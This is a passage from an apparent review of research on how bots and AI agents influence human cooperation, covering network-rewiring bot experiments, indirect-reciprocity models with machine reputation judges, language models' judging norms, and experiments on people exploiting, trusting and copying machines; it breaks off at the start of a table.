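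After each round, the software picked 5% of all pairs of people. One person in each pair could cut their tie if they had one, or create one without the other's consent if they didn't. People could see whether the other person had just cooperated.

In the first experiment, most groups also contained 16 bots, each tied to a different person. Bots that changed the network always cooperated themselves, and gave their human neighbour an extra chance to make or cut a tie. The strategies differed in which ties the bots picked:

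| | Cooperation at the start | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| **No bots** | 65% | 36% |
| **Bots pick ties at random** | 67% | 68% |
| **Bots offer new ties to cooperators** | 70% | 32% |
| **Bots offer to cut ties with defectors** | 60% | 79% |

Each row is an average over eight groups. In two more sets of eight groups, the bots always cooperated or played tit-for-tat but didn't help people change their ties, and they made little difference. Shirado and Christakis estimate that the odds of a person cooperating fell by about 13% a round without bots, 12% with tit-for-tat bots and 11% with bots that always cooperated. With bots that helped people leave defectors, the odds rose by about 9% a round.

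Part of this success came from giving people more chances to change partners. The bots raised the share of pairs given this chance each round from 5% to 16%, and cooperation held steady even when the bots picked the ties at random. An earlier experiment in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans* (Rand, Arbesman and Christakis, 2011) fits this explanation. Without bots, people maintained cooperation if they could change their ties often, but not if they could do so only rarely. They tended to drop defectors and connect to cooperators.

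Choosing which ties to cut held cooperation steady and led cooperators to form clusters. Over time, cooperators came to earn more than defectors, which didn't happen in any of the other conditions. Their higher earnings could help cooperation last, because people who copy high earners would then copy cooperators. At first, cutting ties left people with fewer neighbours to exchange with, but they later formed new ties, and by the last round they had about as many as people in groups without bots.

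The rise from 60% to 79% probably overstates the bots' effect a little, because these groups happened to start below the average of 68% across all conditions, and some of the rise may be a return to normal. Even so, they finished 11 points above that average, while groups without bots finished far below it.

### Why introducing defectors to cooperators failed

The bots that offered new ties failed. They were meant to win defectors over by connecting them with cooperators, but the cooperators couldn't refuse the ties, and a new defecting neighbour made them less likely to keep cooperating. Zhu (2026) explains in *Decision time is associated with future cooperation and social rewiring decisions* that this harm usually outweighs the good influence on the defector.

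Zhu's analysis of an earlier experiment with 1,462 people suggests a further reason. Defectors who decided quickly were more willing to accept new ties than those who hesitated, but less likely to cooperate in the next round. The defectors who accept introductions may therefore be the hardest to change. A bot that measured how long people took to decide might make better choices about whom to introduce, but nobody has tested one.

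### One bot among sixteen people

The second experiment used a single bot with five ties in each group of 16 people. Shirado and Christakis ran eight such groups. The bot always cooperated, and after each round it followed these rules:

- If a neighbour had defected, the bot left and connected to a randomly chosen cooperator.
- If a neighbour had cooperated but was tied to a defector, the bot suggested cutting that tie.
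- If a neighbour and all of the neighbour's neighbours had cooperated, the bot offered the neighbour a tie to another cooperator.

Cooperation was clearly higher than in groups without a bot, and cooperators again formed clusters. More than half of the bot's suggestions eventually came from the third rule. Introductions had failed in the first experiment, but this time the bot introduced two people only if both had just cooperated and its own neighbour had no ties to defectors.

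The bot needed more information than an ordinary player, because it had to know what its neighbours' neighbours had done and find cooperators elsewhere in the network. A platform could easily provide this information, but an independent agent on somebody's phone might not have it. Reputation systems, which also direct help to cooperators, depend on similar information.

### How the experiments compare with the theory

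The theory correctly predicts that Shirado and Christakis's tit-for-tat bots would achieve little. In their game, b was only twice c, and people had about 5.4 neighbours on average, including the bot. With these values, Fu and colleagues' formula gives a threshold of about 39% for tit-for-tat-like bots, but bots made up only about 18% of each person's neighbours. The comparison is rough because real tit-for-tat bots respond a round late and people could change some of their ties.

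The single bot succeeded while filling only one of 17 places, or about 6%, whereas the formula would require more than a third. It did so by changing who was connected to whom, but the theory assumes a fixed network. Both approaches protect clusters of cooperators, though Fu and colleagues' bots do it by changing what people earn from their existing neighbours.

A larger later experiment raises doubts about clustering itself. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, ran the same kind of game in groups of 16 for 15 rounds. A program that could see the whole network recommended ties to make or cut, and people could accept or refuse. It wasn't a player and gave nobody any money. The groups started at about 70% cooperation, and the main results were:

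| | Groups | Cooperation at the end |
|---|---|---|
| **Ties never change** | 11 | 43% |
| **Random recommendations** | 13 | 57% |
| **Rule that clusters cooperators** | 11 | 61% |
| **Strategy learned by a program** | 13 | 78% |

The clustering rule, which McKee and colleagues modelled on Shirado and Christakis's bots, slowed the decline in cooperation but didn't reverse it. This suggests that the jump to 79% in the 2020 experiment may depend on details such as the number of rounds or the money the bots gave, though the test wasn't an exact repeat of that experiment.

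The more successful program had learned by trial and error with simulated people. It often connected defectors to cooperators early in the game, and less often later. It also broke up ties between defectors. Defectors ended up with a few neighbours, nearly all of them cooperators. To check that this pattern explained the program's success, McKee and colleagues wrote a simple rule that made recommendations in the same pattern. In 14 further groups, the rule raised cooperation about as well as the program had.

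Carefully planned introductions to defectors can therefore work. But two findings are hard to reconcile with the theory. First, defectors earned more than cooperators on average throughout the game, so people who copied the highest earners would have moved towards defection. Second, several groups became fully connected. In a fixed network of that kind, defectors always earn more than cooperators, so the theory wouldn't favour cooperation at any value of b/c. McKee and colleagues suggest that fairness and a wish to conform also influence people.

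In Shirado and Christakis's data, people cooperated more when they had fewer neighbours and when more of those neighbours cooperated. That helps explain why small, cooperative neighbourhoods could get defectors to cooperate even though defecting paid better. It also suggests that models in which people only copy high earners may underestimate the influence of a well-connected group of cooperators.

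### Paying for the bots and keeping them

Nobody has tested the intermediate optimum with people. Shirado and Christakis used either 16 bots or one, with different strategies, and didn't vary the number while keeping the strategy the same. They also placed the bots in the networks themselves, so the experiment didn't test whether people would choose to own one.

The researchers supplied the money the bots gave people. The 16 bots gave $1.60 a round, or $48 over a whole game, and the single bot gave 50 cents a round, or $15. If the bots followed the same rules as the players, a bot's owner would pay 5 cents per neighbour and receive 10 cents from each neighbour who cooperated. A bot that always cooperated would make money if more than half of its neighbours also cooperated, as they did with the most successful bots. It would still earn less than a bot that defected in the same position. McKee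 and colleagues' program avoids this cost because it only makes recommendations. A social media platform could add a similar program to the system it already uses to suggest contacts.

It doesn't seem necessary to hide which members are bots. In eight more groups, Shirado and Christakis told people which neighbours were bots and which suggestions came from them, and the bots that helped people leave defectors still worked. Telling people could do more harm where they have to give to bots directly. Harrell and Traeger (2025), in *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, found that people in fixed networks of four gave about half a token less, out of ten, when they knew two members were bots.

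It is also unclear whether cooperation would continue without the bots. The single bot moved to the edge of the network in later rounds as people formed cooperative clusters, which suggests that the group needed it less. But the bot stayed until the end of each game, which lasted about 24 minutes. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* identifies the link between such short experiments and long-run evolutionary models as an open problem. A simple first test would be to remove the bot halfway through a longer game.

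## Machines in populations that rely on reputation

The bots that helped people leave defectors had to know how strangers elsewhere in the network had behaved. In everyday life, people learn this from reputation. They help those who are known to help others, so a stranger may repay a good deed, which is called *indirect reciprocity*. *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions* notes that many experiments have found it and that online trade depends heavily on it. Nearly all the evidence about machines in populations that rely on reputation comes from mathematics and simulation, so "people" again means simulated people unless an experiment is mentioned.

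### Who earns a good name

The models use the donation game with separate roles. A donor decides whether to help a recipient, and an observer then gives the donor a good or bad reputation. The observer's rule is called a *social norm*. Four norms appear in most studies, and they agree that helping a good recipient is good and refusing one is bad. They differ when the recipient is bad:

| Norm | Helping someone bad | Refusing someone bad | People in good standing |
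|---|---|---|---|
| **Image score** | Good | Bad | 50% |
| **Simple standing** | Good | Good | 97% |
| **Shunning** | Bad | Bad | 21% |
| **Stern judging** | Bad | Good | 96% |

The last column follows from the formulas used for the simulations in *Artificial Agents Facilitate Human Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2024). It assumes that everyone helps only people with good reputations, and that players make each of three errors 1% of the time: acting wrongly, recording a reputation wrongly and misreading one. Under image score and shunning, a person who refuses to help a known defector loses their own good reputation. Others then refuse to help that person and lose theirs, so a few mistakes damage many reputations. Simple standing and stern judging prevent this by treating a justified refusal as good.

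*Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020) found, in experiments with everyday scenarios, that people withheld judgement on justified refusals, where someone declines to help a person with a bad reputation. Simple standing and stern judging both count these refusals as good, so results that depend on either rule may be too optimistic.

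Players can be unconditional cooperators, defectors or *discriminators*, who help only those with a good reputation. A discriminating machine in these models looks up how its partner behaved in the past, whereas those in one-shot games had to predict what their partner would do.

Some evidence suggests that people give machines reputations too. In *Cooperation Through Indirect Reciprocity in Child-Robot Interactions* (Neto, Pires and colleagues, 2025), children aged 8 to 10 watched a robot play a stag hunt with another child, using LEGO bricks. Of those who saw it cooperate, 81% then cooperated with it, compared with 36% of those who saw it defect. In a stag hunt, a player does best by cooperating with a partner who also cooperates, so the experiment shows that reputation affects trust, but not that children would make a sacrifice to reward a robot.

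### A few discriminating machines among defectors

Pires and Santos simulated populations of 100 in which everyone agreed about who was good. When b was twice c, people mostly defected if there were no machines. Under simple standing and stern judging, replacing 4 to 5% of the population with discriminating machines was enough to make cooperation widespread. Cooperation rose less under image score and hardly at all under shunning. When b was only 1.1 times c, about 15% of the population had to be machines for cooperation to become widespread.

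These shares are surprisingly small in view of what the players earn. Suppose a share x of the population discriminates and the rest defect, under simple standing or stern judging. Discriminators nearly always have a good name. A defector has one only if their last recipient was bad, so the share of the population in good standing is g = 1/(2 − x). If everyone gives once and receives once per round, the average payoffs are:

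- Discriminators: bx − cg
- Defectors: bx(1 − g)

The difference is g(bx − c), so discriminators earn more only if x is greater than c/b. If b is twice c, x must be more than half the population, the same threshold that discriminatory machines face in one-shot games.

Copying makes up most of the gap. In the main simulations, people could copy machines, but machines never changed. If machines make up a share α of the population, all x discriminators can attract imitators, but only x − α of them can switch to defection. Discriminators spread if

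x > (x − α)e^(βd)

where d = g(c − bx) is how much less a discriminator earns than a defector. With c = 1 and an imitation strength of 1, this holds at every stage once machines exceed about 6% of the population for b = 2, or 13% for b = 1.1. These figures are close to the simulated ones, which also include luck and random experimentation.

Pires and Santos also ran simulations in which people couldn't copy machines. The machines still helped, but less. With 5% machines, discriminating people need to reach 45% of the population by chance, instead of 50%. The very low tipping points therefore depend on people copying machines, as does the success of Samaritans in one-shot games.

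The machines' owners lose money until the population tips to cooperation. Under these two norms, about half of the defectors have a good reputation at any time, because they have just refused to help someone with a bad one. A lone machine helps these defectors and gets nothing back, so it isn't entry-resilient. At an adoption share of 5%, with b = 2 and c = 1, an owner loses about 0.41 a round while defectors gain 0.05. If people never change their behavior, owners earn more than they did before adoption only when the adoption share is above 29%, and more than defectors only when it is above 50%. But once the population tips, everyone earns nearly 1 a round, so a sponsor who can survive the early losses may recover them.

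Image score is better for a first owner, because defectors almost never have a good reputation under it and a lone machine gives away very little. But it also produces less cooperation.

### Machines that people always trust or never trust

Some people may trust or distrust all machines regardless of what the machines do. Pires and Santos represented this by fixing the machines' reputations. Discriminating machines that always counted as good raised cooperation sharply under all four norms, even shunning. Helping such a machine always counts as helping somebody good, so people can rely on it to regain a good name. If everyone discriminates under shunning, the formulas imply that a 10% share of these machines raises the share of people in good standing from 21% to 73%. Pires and Santos caution that this is no reason to trust AI uncritically.

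A few machines that always counted as bad also helped, because they still rewarded good people and gave others a strategy to copy. Larger numbers of them reduced cooperation, since discriminators do not cooperate with such machines and the machines do not cooperate with one another.

### Machines that always help and machines that never do

Machines that always helped left people's behaviour largely unchanged. They gave people with good reputations no more help than anyone else, so, like the Samaritans in one-shot games, they could spread cooperation only by example. At this imitation strength, they would have to make up about 63% of the population to do that.

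In the simulations by Pires and Santos, machines that never helped did far more damage. A small share of them destroyed all cooperation, under every norm and even when the benefit was large. That is worrying for any open platform where one person can add many bots.

However, this result is hard to explain from payoffs. If b is five times c, discriminators earn more than defectors under simple standing or stern judging as long as discriminators make up over a fifth of the population. By the rough calculation above, which leaves out chance and unconditional cooperators, 5% constant defectors should do little harm.

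Other models also differ on how much harm to expect. In *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, adding individuals who could only defect raised cooperation under image score. This may be because discriminating keeps saving people money when some defectors are always present, so people don't drift into helping everyone. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* modelled a population with 20% permanent defectors whom discriminators couldn't copy, and found that the defectors lowered cooperation. The danger that Pires and Santos found is worth testing for, but we don't yet know how many bad bots a reputation system can tolerate.

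Letting people avoid defectors may be a better defence. In the partner-choice model, cooperation rose from 52% to 96% when players could choose their partners, a much larger effect than the permanent defectors had. The experiments in which people could drop defecting neighbours also support this.

### When people disagree about each other

In the models so far, everyone agrees on each person's reputation. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* compares this to a central authority announcing each reputation. Without one, people see different events and make different mistakes, so they can disagree.

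Suppose Ana refuses to help Ben because she saw him turn somebody away. Carla didn't see that and still thinks well of Ben, so she concludes that Ana has wronged a good person. When Carla later refuses to help Ana, people who think well of Ana will think badly of Carla. Each refusal seems fair to the person who makes it but unfair to somebody else, which leads to more refusals. This is called the *punishment dilemma*.

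Stern judging, one of the best norms when reputations are public, fails completely when they are private. *Institutions of public judgment established by social contract and taxation* (Kessinger and Plotkin, 2024) explains that an observer approves of a discriminator only if the two agree about the recipient. When their opinions are unrelated, they agree half the time. The observer approves of a defector whenever the observer thinks the recipient is bad, which is also half the time. Everyone therefore has a good reputation with half the population, and defectors receive as much help as discriminators without giving any. By contrast, with a single public judge who is wrong 2% of the time, discriminators could keep defectors out as long as b was more than about 1.04 times c.

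### One machine with one record

Pires and Santos (2025), in *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity*, asked whether a machine could restore cooperation when people keep private opinions of others. Their discriminating machine may have many copies, like a chatbot, but all of them share one record. They measured its presence by τ, the share of people's interactions that are with the machine, not its share of the population. People never copy the machine in this model, so it can influence them only through payoffs and reputations.

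People also judge the machine by image score, whatever norm they apply to each other. Pires and Santos base this on research showing that people judge humans mainly by their intentions and machines mainly by their actions.

When b was three times c and there was no machine, everyone ended up defecting under all four norms. Having a small share of interactions with the machine greatly increased cooperation under simple standing and also increased it under image score. Stern judging and shunning needed a larger share, at which point cooperation jumped and almost everyone cooperated.

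The machine learns from its own encounters, and anyone who refuses to help it gets a bad mark. Defectors therefore build up a bad record with the machine even if people can't agree about them. The machine then refuses to help them, which makes defection less profitable.

The machine also gives people a shared basis for judging others. Once it helps most people, it has a good reputation with most of them, so observers tend to approve of those who help it and disapprove of those who refuse. This widens the gap between cooperators' and defectors' reputations among people, so those who base their help on reputation can direct it better.

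The equations for stern judging, ignoring mistakes and people who themselves discriminate, give the share of interactions the machine must take part in for cooperation to do better than defection. When b is three times c, that share must exceed two thirds in a population of defectors. If everyone already cooperates, the threshold is c/b, or one third. In a small population, chance could decide the outcome when the share is between one third and two thirds.

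Cooperation can rise without more agreement. Adding the machine reduced disagreement under simple standing and stern judging but increased it under shunning, where people had mostly agreed that everyone was bad. When people also applied stern judging to the machine, it could still produce cooperation, but their opinions of each other stayed as divided as before, so the machine was doing all the sorting.

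### Leaving the judging to the machine

After the change to cooperation, most people in the simulations helped everyone, and only a minority discriminated. Pires and Santos conclude that if people meet the machine often enough and it can identify defectors, they will eventually leave discrimination to it. Each person has reason to do so, because the machine already makes defection unprofitable, and anyone who also refuses to help defectors risks offending people who see those defectors differently.

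Pires and Santos didn't simulate what happens if the machine then disappears, but their other results suggest that cooperation wouldn't last. The people left behind would mostly be unconditional cooperators with private opinions, and in their model people without the machine end up defecting. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, examined more than a million combinations of strategies and norms and similarly found that if people in good standing don't refuse bad partners, they behave like unconditional cooperators, and defectors can invade directly in prisoner's dilemmas.

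The collapse could be quick. In a population of unconditional cooperators, a defector earns c more than everyone else. With c = 1 and an imitation strength of 1, defectors would grow from 1% to 99% of the population by the time each person had compared themselves with about 20 others. Cooperation could also collapse while the machine was still in use. In the stern judging example, cooperation would become unprofitable if the machine's share of interactions fell from half to below a third, perhaps because a competitor took some of its users.

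Mistakes are also more serious when everyone relies on the same record. Pires and Santos assume that all copies of the machine share any error in its record of a person. If only 90% of its judgments are correct, the one-third threshold rises to about 42%. With b = 3, c = 1 and half of all interactions involving the machine, a cooperative person normally earns 2 a round, but only 0.5 while the machine wrongly labels them bad. Neighbours who help everybody have no reason to check whether the label is fair.

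### Checking the judge

Models of human institutions suggest some safeguards. Radzvilavicius, Kessinger and Plotkin (2021), in *Adherence to public institutions that foster cooperation*, modelled a panel that announces everyone's reputation. The best panel always had at least two members, and two were usually enough. Under the norms of stern judging and simple standing, the panel worked best when it called people good only if all members agreed, while image score and shunning needed a more tolerant panel. Members make mistakes independently in this model, so two copies of the same machine would not provide the same protection.

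People who followed the panel often did better than those who trusted their own judgement, so following it spread. Once everybody followed it, anyone who went back to their own judgement did worse, because they refused to cooperate with people whom everyone else considered good. This stability is useful if the panel judges well, but the same pressure could discourage individuals from leaving a panel that judges badly.

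Defectors also have a reason to bribe a central judge. Kessinger and Plotkin considered defectors who pay the judge for a good reputation. Suppose a population of 100 has one judge, who is wrong 2% of the time and receives a tenth of what people gain from cooperation. If audits have less than about a 1.2% chance of catching a corrupt judge each round, these defectors can spread no matter how valuable cooperation is. If the chance is 10%, cooperation is safe from them when its benefit, b, is more than about 2.2 times its cost, c. A machine judge has no salary to lose, but the company that operates it could sell good reputations, so audits would have to cover the company.

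The norm a machine applies also matters. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) gave 21 language models 43,200 short scenarios and asked whether the donor deserved a good reputation. Nearly all the models gave matching answers when the recipient had a good reputation, but their answers differed when the recipient had a bad one. Most models applied norms between image score and simple standing, and only Llama 3.3 70B came close to stern judging.

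Pires and colleagues then simulated populations in which everyone accepted a model's verdicts. With public reputations and b five times c, cooperation was about 96% under stern judging, 75% under simple standing, 51% under image score and 24% under shunning. Llama's norm did best of those compared when reputations were public, but produced almost no cooperation when reputations were private. Newer models have replaced those in the study, and their norms may differ, since even models from the same family disagreed.

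Instructions can change a model's norm, but they don't always improve it. Models told to maximise cooperation moved towards image score, which does only moderately well when reputations are public. Most models also judged people somewhat differently depending on the gender and cultural background their names suggested. Pires and colleagues point out that nobody designed these norms to sustain cooperation, and that researchers have hardly studied whether people would follow a model's advice about whom to help.

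Some remedies for disagreement don't need a central judge. Radzvilavicius and colleagues describe one in which people judge a refusal to help by what the donor believed about the recipient, although this takes effort and donors can lie about their beliefs. Gossip can also bring opinions closer, among people and among language-model agents. *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* replaces the division into good and bad with a finer scale, as many real rating systems do. If a machine supported any of these remedies and was then switched off, people would still be able to recognise defectors themselves.

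## How people treat cooperative machines in experiments

Models of hybrid populations rest on guesses about how people respond to cooperative machines. People might return a machine's cooperation, copy it or take advantage of it, and the models' results depend on which they do. Samaritan machines, for example, spread cooperation only if people copy them. Experiments with paid participants can test these guesses. In describing them, this section uses "people" to mean real people rather than the people in a model.

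Many experiments have found that people cooperate less with a partner they know to be a machine, an effect called the *machine penalty*. In *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner (2026) review this research and conclude that AI does not consistently strengthen or weaken cooperation. They point out that people may respond to what a machine partner does without feeling obliged to reciprocate.

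### Trusting machines and exploiting them

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine online experiments with about 2,000 people, most of whom played one game once. Participants knew whether their partner was a person or an AI agent. The AI agents cooperated as often as people in the same role had.

In the Trust game, the first player can either cooperate or end the game, which gives each player 30 points. If the first player cooperates, the second decides whether each player gets 70 points or the second gets 100 and the first gets nothing. Karpus and colleagues also used a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and the snowdrift game, which they call Chicken. Each point was worth 2 cents.

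| | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust, first player** | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| **Trust, second player** | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| **Snowdrift** | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| **Stag hunt** | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a person, so distrust doesn't explain the gap. A wish to beat the machine doesn't explain it either, because people exploited the AI mainly when they gained from doing so. In the stag hunt, defecting against a cooperator leaves a player ahead of the partner but with less money than cooperating would, and few people did it.

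The gap was by far the largest for second players in the trust game, who already knew that the AI had cooperated. The evidence from the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game is weaker, because Karpus and colleagues used one-sided tests and both results would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance in two-sided tests.

Another of the nine experiments used a game in which the second player could be kind to the first but had nothing to gain by it. Of the first players who received this kindness, 43% returned it when the second player was a person and 22% when it was an AI. Those who exploited the AI felt much less guilty than those who exploited a person.

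### What exploitation costs an owner

These results allow a rough test of entry. Suppose an agent always cooperates as the first player in the Trust game on its owner's behalf. It earns 70 if the second player cooperates and nothing otherwise, while ending the game earns a guaranteed 30. Cooperating therefore earns more on average only if more than 43% of second players cooperate too.

In the American data, 34% of second players returned an AI's cooperation, so an agent that cooperates first would earn about 24 points on average. Its owner would do better by trusting nobody. Playing in person would be much better still, since a person who cooperates first earns about 53 points. By this measure, the agent isn't entry-resilient. Agents that must give something up before their partner decides, such as a household scheduler that moves first, are the most exposed.

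The result might be different in another country. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, repeated the Trust game and the prisoner's dilemma with 600 people in Japan between June and August 2021, and compared them with the earlier American participants:

| | United States, with a person | United States, with an AI | Japan, with a person | Japan, with an AI |
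|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trust, second player cooperates** | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| **Average earnings from cooperating first** | 53 | 24 | 46 | 39 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma, player cooperates** | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

In Japan, the same agent would earn 39 points, more than the safe 30. The difference between the countries in the Trust game is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in the prisoner's dilemma is less clear. People in Japan may also cooperate slightly less with AI than with people. There, 61% cooperated with an AI that had cooperated or that they expected to cooperate, compared with 69% for a person. That gap wasn't statistically significant, but an experiment of this size could easily miss a real gap of 8 percentage points.

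Guilt may be part of the explanation. People who had exploited an AI rated their guilt on a scale from 0 to 6, averaging 2.5 in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. But they gave these ratings after making their choice, so the ratings don't show that guilt caused the choice.

### When the partners meet again

In a repeated game, a machine can respond to exploitation. *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation* (Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues, 2019) reported the best-known test. In an online experiment, 698 people played at least 50 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with either another person or a learning program called S++. About half were misinformed about which they were playing with.

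People cooperated in 46% of rounds with the program and 41% with a person. But those who believed their partner was a bot cooperated about 10 percentage points less, which was enough to cancel the program's advantage. This difference wasn't significant in the first round but appeared in the second and third, even when supposed bots and supposed humans had made the same moves.

The penalty mattered less as the game went on. Cooperation between people declined, while S++ kept its partners' cooperation steady, so by the end S++ did about as well as a person even when its partners were told it was a program. Another 190 participants read beforehand that people do better if they treat the bot like a human, but this advice made no difference.

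Disclosure also changed the program's behavior. S++ first aims for the payoff from mutual cooperation and lowers its target when it earns less. The lower the target, the less likely it is to try for mutual cooperation. When people knew it was a bot, they defected more often, so its target fell further. Exploitation can therefore make a learning agent less cooperative even if its owner never switches it off. An agent with a fixed strategy avoids this problem, but its owner continues to bear the losses.

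The agent's strategy matters too. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two online experiments with 4,171 American adults in total. Participants first played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a partner described as a bot or a human. All these partners were simple programs, so any difference between the "bot" and "human" groups came from the description.

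People were more likely to cooperate with programs that played tit-for-tat or always cooperated than with ones that chose at random, and less likely to cooperate if they thought their partner was a bot. Over ten rounds, they increasingly took advantage of always-cooperating partners they thought were bots, compared with those they thought were human. But when partners always defected, people stopped cooperating sooner with those they thought were human.

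### When people can talk to the machine

Most of these machines couldn't hold a conversation, but the partner in *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) was GPT-5.2, a language model from OpenAI, and participants knew this. Between March and June 2026, 234 people at two British universities played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas with T = 37, R = 30, P = 17 and S = 0. After every round, a game continued with probability 0.8, so games lasted five rounds on average.

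| | Participants' cooperation | Both sides cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| **AI, no chat** | 49% | 45% |
| **AI, chat before the first round only** | 84% | 81% |
| **AI, chat before every round** | 85% | 83% |
| **Person, chat before every round** | About 77% | 69% |

One conversation was enough to produce high cooperation, and people who could chat cooperated at least as much with the AI as with a person. This is the strongest evidence so far that telling people their partner is an AI doesn't have to reduce cooperation. GPT-5.2 made cooperation easier by nearly always cooperating at the start and mostly playing tit-for-tat afterwards. When cooperation broke down, the person had almost always defected first.

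The groups that chatted with the AI were in Lancaster and the other two groups were in Birmingham, so differences between the cities could have affected both main comparisons. Anwar and Georgalos don't expect this to matter, because the students and procedures were similar. Also, no pairs of people played without chat, so we can't tell whether there was a machine penalty that chat could have removed.

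The results without chat are encouraging for entry. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that about 40% of these participants always defected. Suppose, as a simplification, that the other 60% start by cooperating and stop if the partner defects. In a game of average length, different agents would then earn:

| | From people who always defect | From the others | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit-for-tat agent** | 68 | 150 | 117 |
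| **Agent that always defects** | 85 | 105 | 97 |
| **Agent that always cooperates** | 0 | 150 | 90 |

A tit-for-tat agent earns its owner more than one that always defects, as long as more than 27% of people return cooperation. An agent that always cooperates earns less than either. So although people exploit machines, a conditional cooperator could enter this population profitably if it met the same people repeatedly. The calculation leaves out the price of the agent and any further penalty people impose on agents with owners.

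Conversation may create a different weakness by leading people to stop retaliating. When players chatted before every round, tit-for-tat was the most common strategy against a person, used by about 40%. Against the AI, an estimated 40% of people cooperated unconditionally and none played tit-for-tat. An AI that later starts defecting could easily exploit people who don't retaliate, just as unconditional cooperators allow defectors to return in the evolutionary models. But this estimate is uncertain because nearly everyone cooperated, and the two strategies look the same until somebody defects.

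### Who receives the machine's earnings

A real agent usually has an owner, so exploiting it takes money from a person or a company. Many experiments leave out the owner, which could make exploitation look more common than it would be in practice. In some later Trust games by Karpus and colleagues, the AI earned money for an institution, and people still exploited it. But people may feel less sympathy for an institution than for an individual.

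Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in the working paper *Exploiting the machine*, studied an artificial agent that acted on behalf of another person. In one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, people were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a human partner. When the game lasted a fixed number of rounds, they were less likely to cooperate with the agent, and more likely to defect while expecting it to cooperate.

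People may not have penalized machines in the one-shot games because the machines had a human owner, but that leaves the penalty in the repeated games unexplained. Perhaps people who know how many rounds remain can plan when to stop cooperating, and have fewer scruples about doing so with a machine, but nobody has tested this. Tuloisela (2024), a student thesis reviewing earlier experiments, concludes more optimistically that people's concern for others tends to persist when a human receives the AI's earnings. The evidence on whether having a human owner helps is therefore mixed, and an owner shouldn't count on sympathy.

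Chance explains some of the disagreement between studies. The machine penalty in the American prisoner's dilemma was 13 percentage points, with about 100 people facing each kind of partner. In experiments of that size, the measured difference typically varies by about 7 points between samples, so a real penalty would often not be statistically significant. *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation* (Bazazi et al., 2025) tested 402 people with partners labelled as human or AI, and Mutzner and colleagues cite it as a null result. *Experimental Exploration* (2025) found that cooperation depended on what people believed about their partner, but it had only 30 participants.

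### When one member of a group is a machine

Mutzner and colleagues studied group projects in which three people and one bot contributed to a common pot. Some groups learned that the fourth member was an AI, while others believed it was a person, but average contributions differed by only 0.4 tokens out of a possible 100. In both kinds of group, people gave more when the rest of the group had given more in the previous round.

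Mutzner and colleagues conclude that any effect of the label was smaller than 5 tokens. People typically contributed about 40 tokens, so there could still be a modest penalty of less than an eighth. They chose the 5-token margin after planning the experiment.

This result doesn't contradict the finding that people exploit a machine when they play with it alone, because participants in these groups couldn't easily single out the AI. They saw only the total contribution, so they couldn't tell whether the AI had been generous. Everyone shared the pot, so they also couldn't exploit the AI without exploiting two other people. A residents' association with one artificial agent might work much like these groups, but a private deal with that agent would be more like the Trust game.

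The proportion of machines may also matter. Mutzner and colleagues contrast their findings with a 2025 experiment by Makovi and colleagues, in which people believed that all their partners were machines and cooperated less. Punishment alone raised cooperation but didn't close the gap, whereas combining punishment with rewards did. If people behave well towards a machine mainly because other people are in the group, cooperation could weaken as the proportion of machines rises. Testing this would require groups that differ only in the number of machines.

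### Do people copy machines?

Exploitation determines what a machine earns, but the results of some models also depend on people copying what the machine does. *Irrational herding persists in human-bot interactions* (Verginer, Vaccario and Ronzani, 2025) tested whether people follow a crowd of bots. Each of 1,997 British participants played 11 rounds with 20 bots. The share of bots that cooperated rose from 10% in the first round to 90% in the last. Half of the participants knew that the other players were bots.

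The rules amounted to a snowdrift game in which cooperating paid more if fewer than half of the bots cooperated, and defecting paid more if more than half did. Anyone who followed the majority therefore earned less. Verginer and colleagues found that once most of the bots cooperated, 30% of people cooperated more often, 50% cooperated less often and 20% didn't change. Knowing that the others were bots made almost no difference to what people did.

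The 30% is weaker evidence of copying than it seems. Someone who chose at random would have about a 38% chance of cooperating more in the last five rounds than in the first five, and so of counting as a follower. The bots also only became more cooperative, so people who grew more cooperative during the game for other reasons would count as followers too.

The averages suggest that payoffs influenced people more than what most of the bots did. About 64% of people cooperated when the bots were evenly split, and 52% when nine tenths of the bots cooperated. People moved slightly toward the more profitable choice, although far more of them cooperated than pure self-interest would predict. This is mildly reassuring for a designer who adds defecting machines to a snowdrift game in the hope that people will compensate by cooperating more.

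The experiment supports the assumption that people respond to a crowd of bots much as they respond to a crowd of people. It doesn't show how often a person would copy a single cooperative machine that earns less than they do, and Samaritans depend on such copying. To measure this, researchers would have to show people what each machine chose and earned, and then see whom they copy.

### Does cooperation carry over to other people?

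Cooperation could also spread without copying in this strict sense. After the ten rounds with a program, Harrell and Traeger had their participants play ten more rounds with a real person who was new to them. To see the size of the effects, imagine someone who would otherwise cooperate half the time with the new partner. The estimates imply these chances of cooperation, mostly at the start of the second game:

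| | First experiment | Second experiment |
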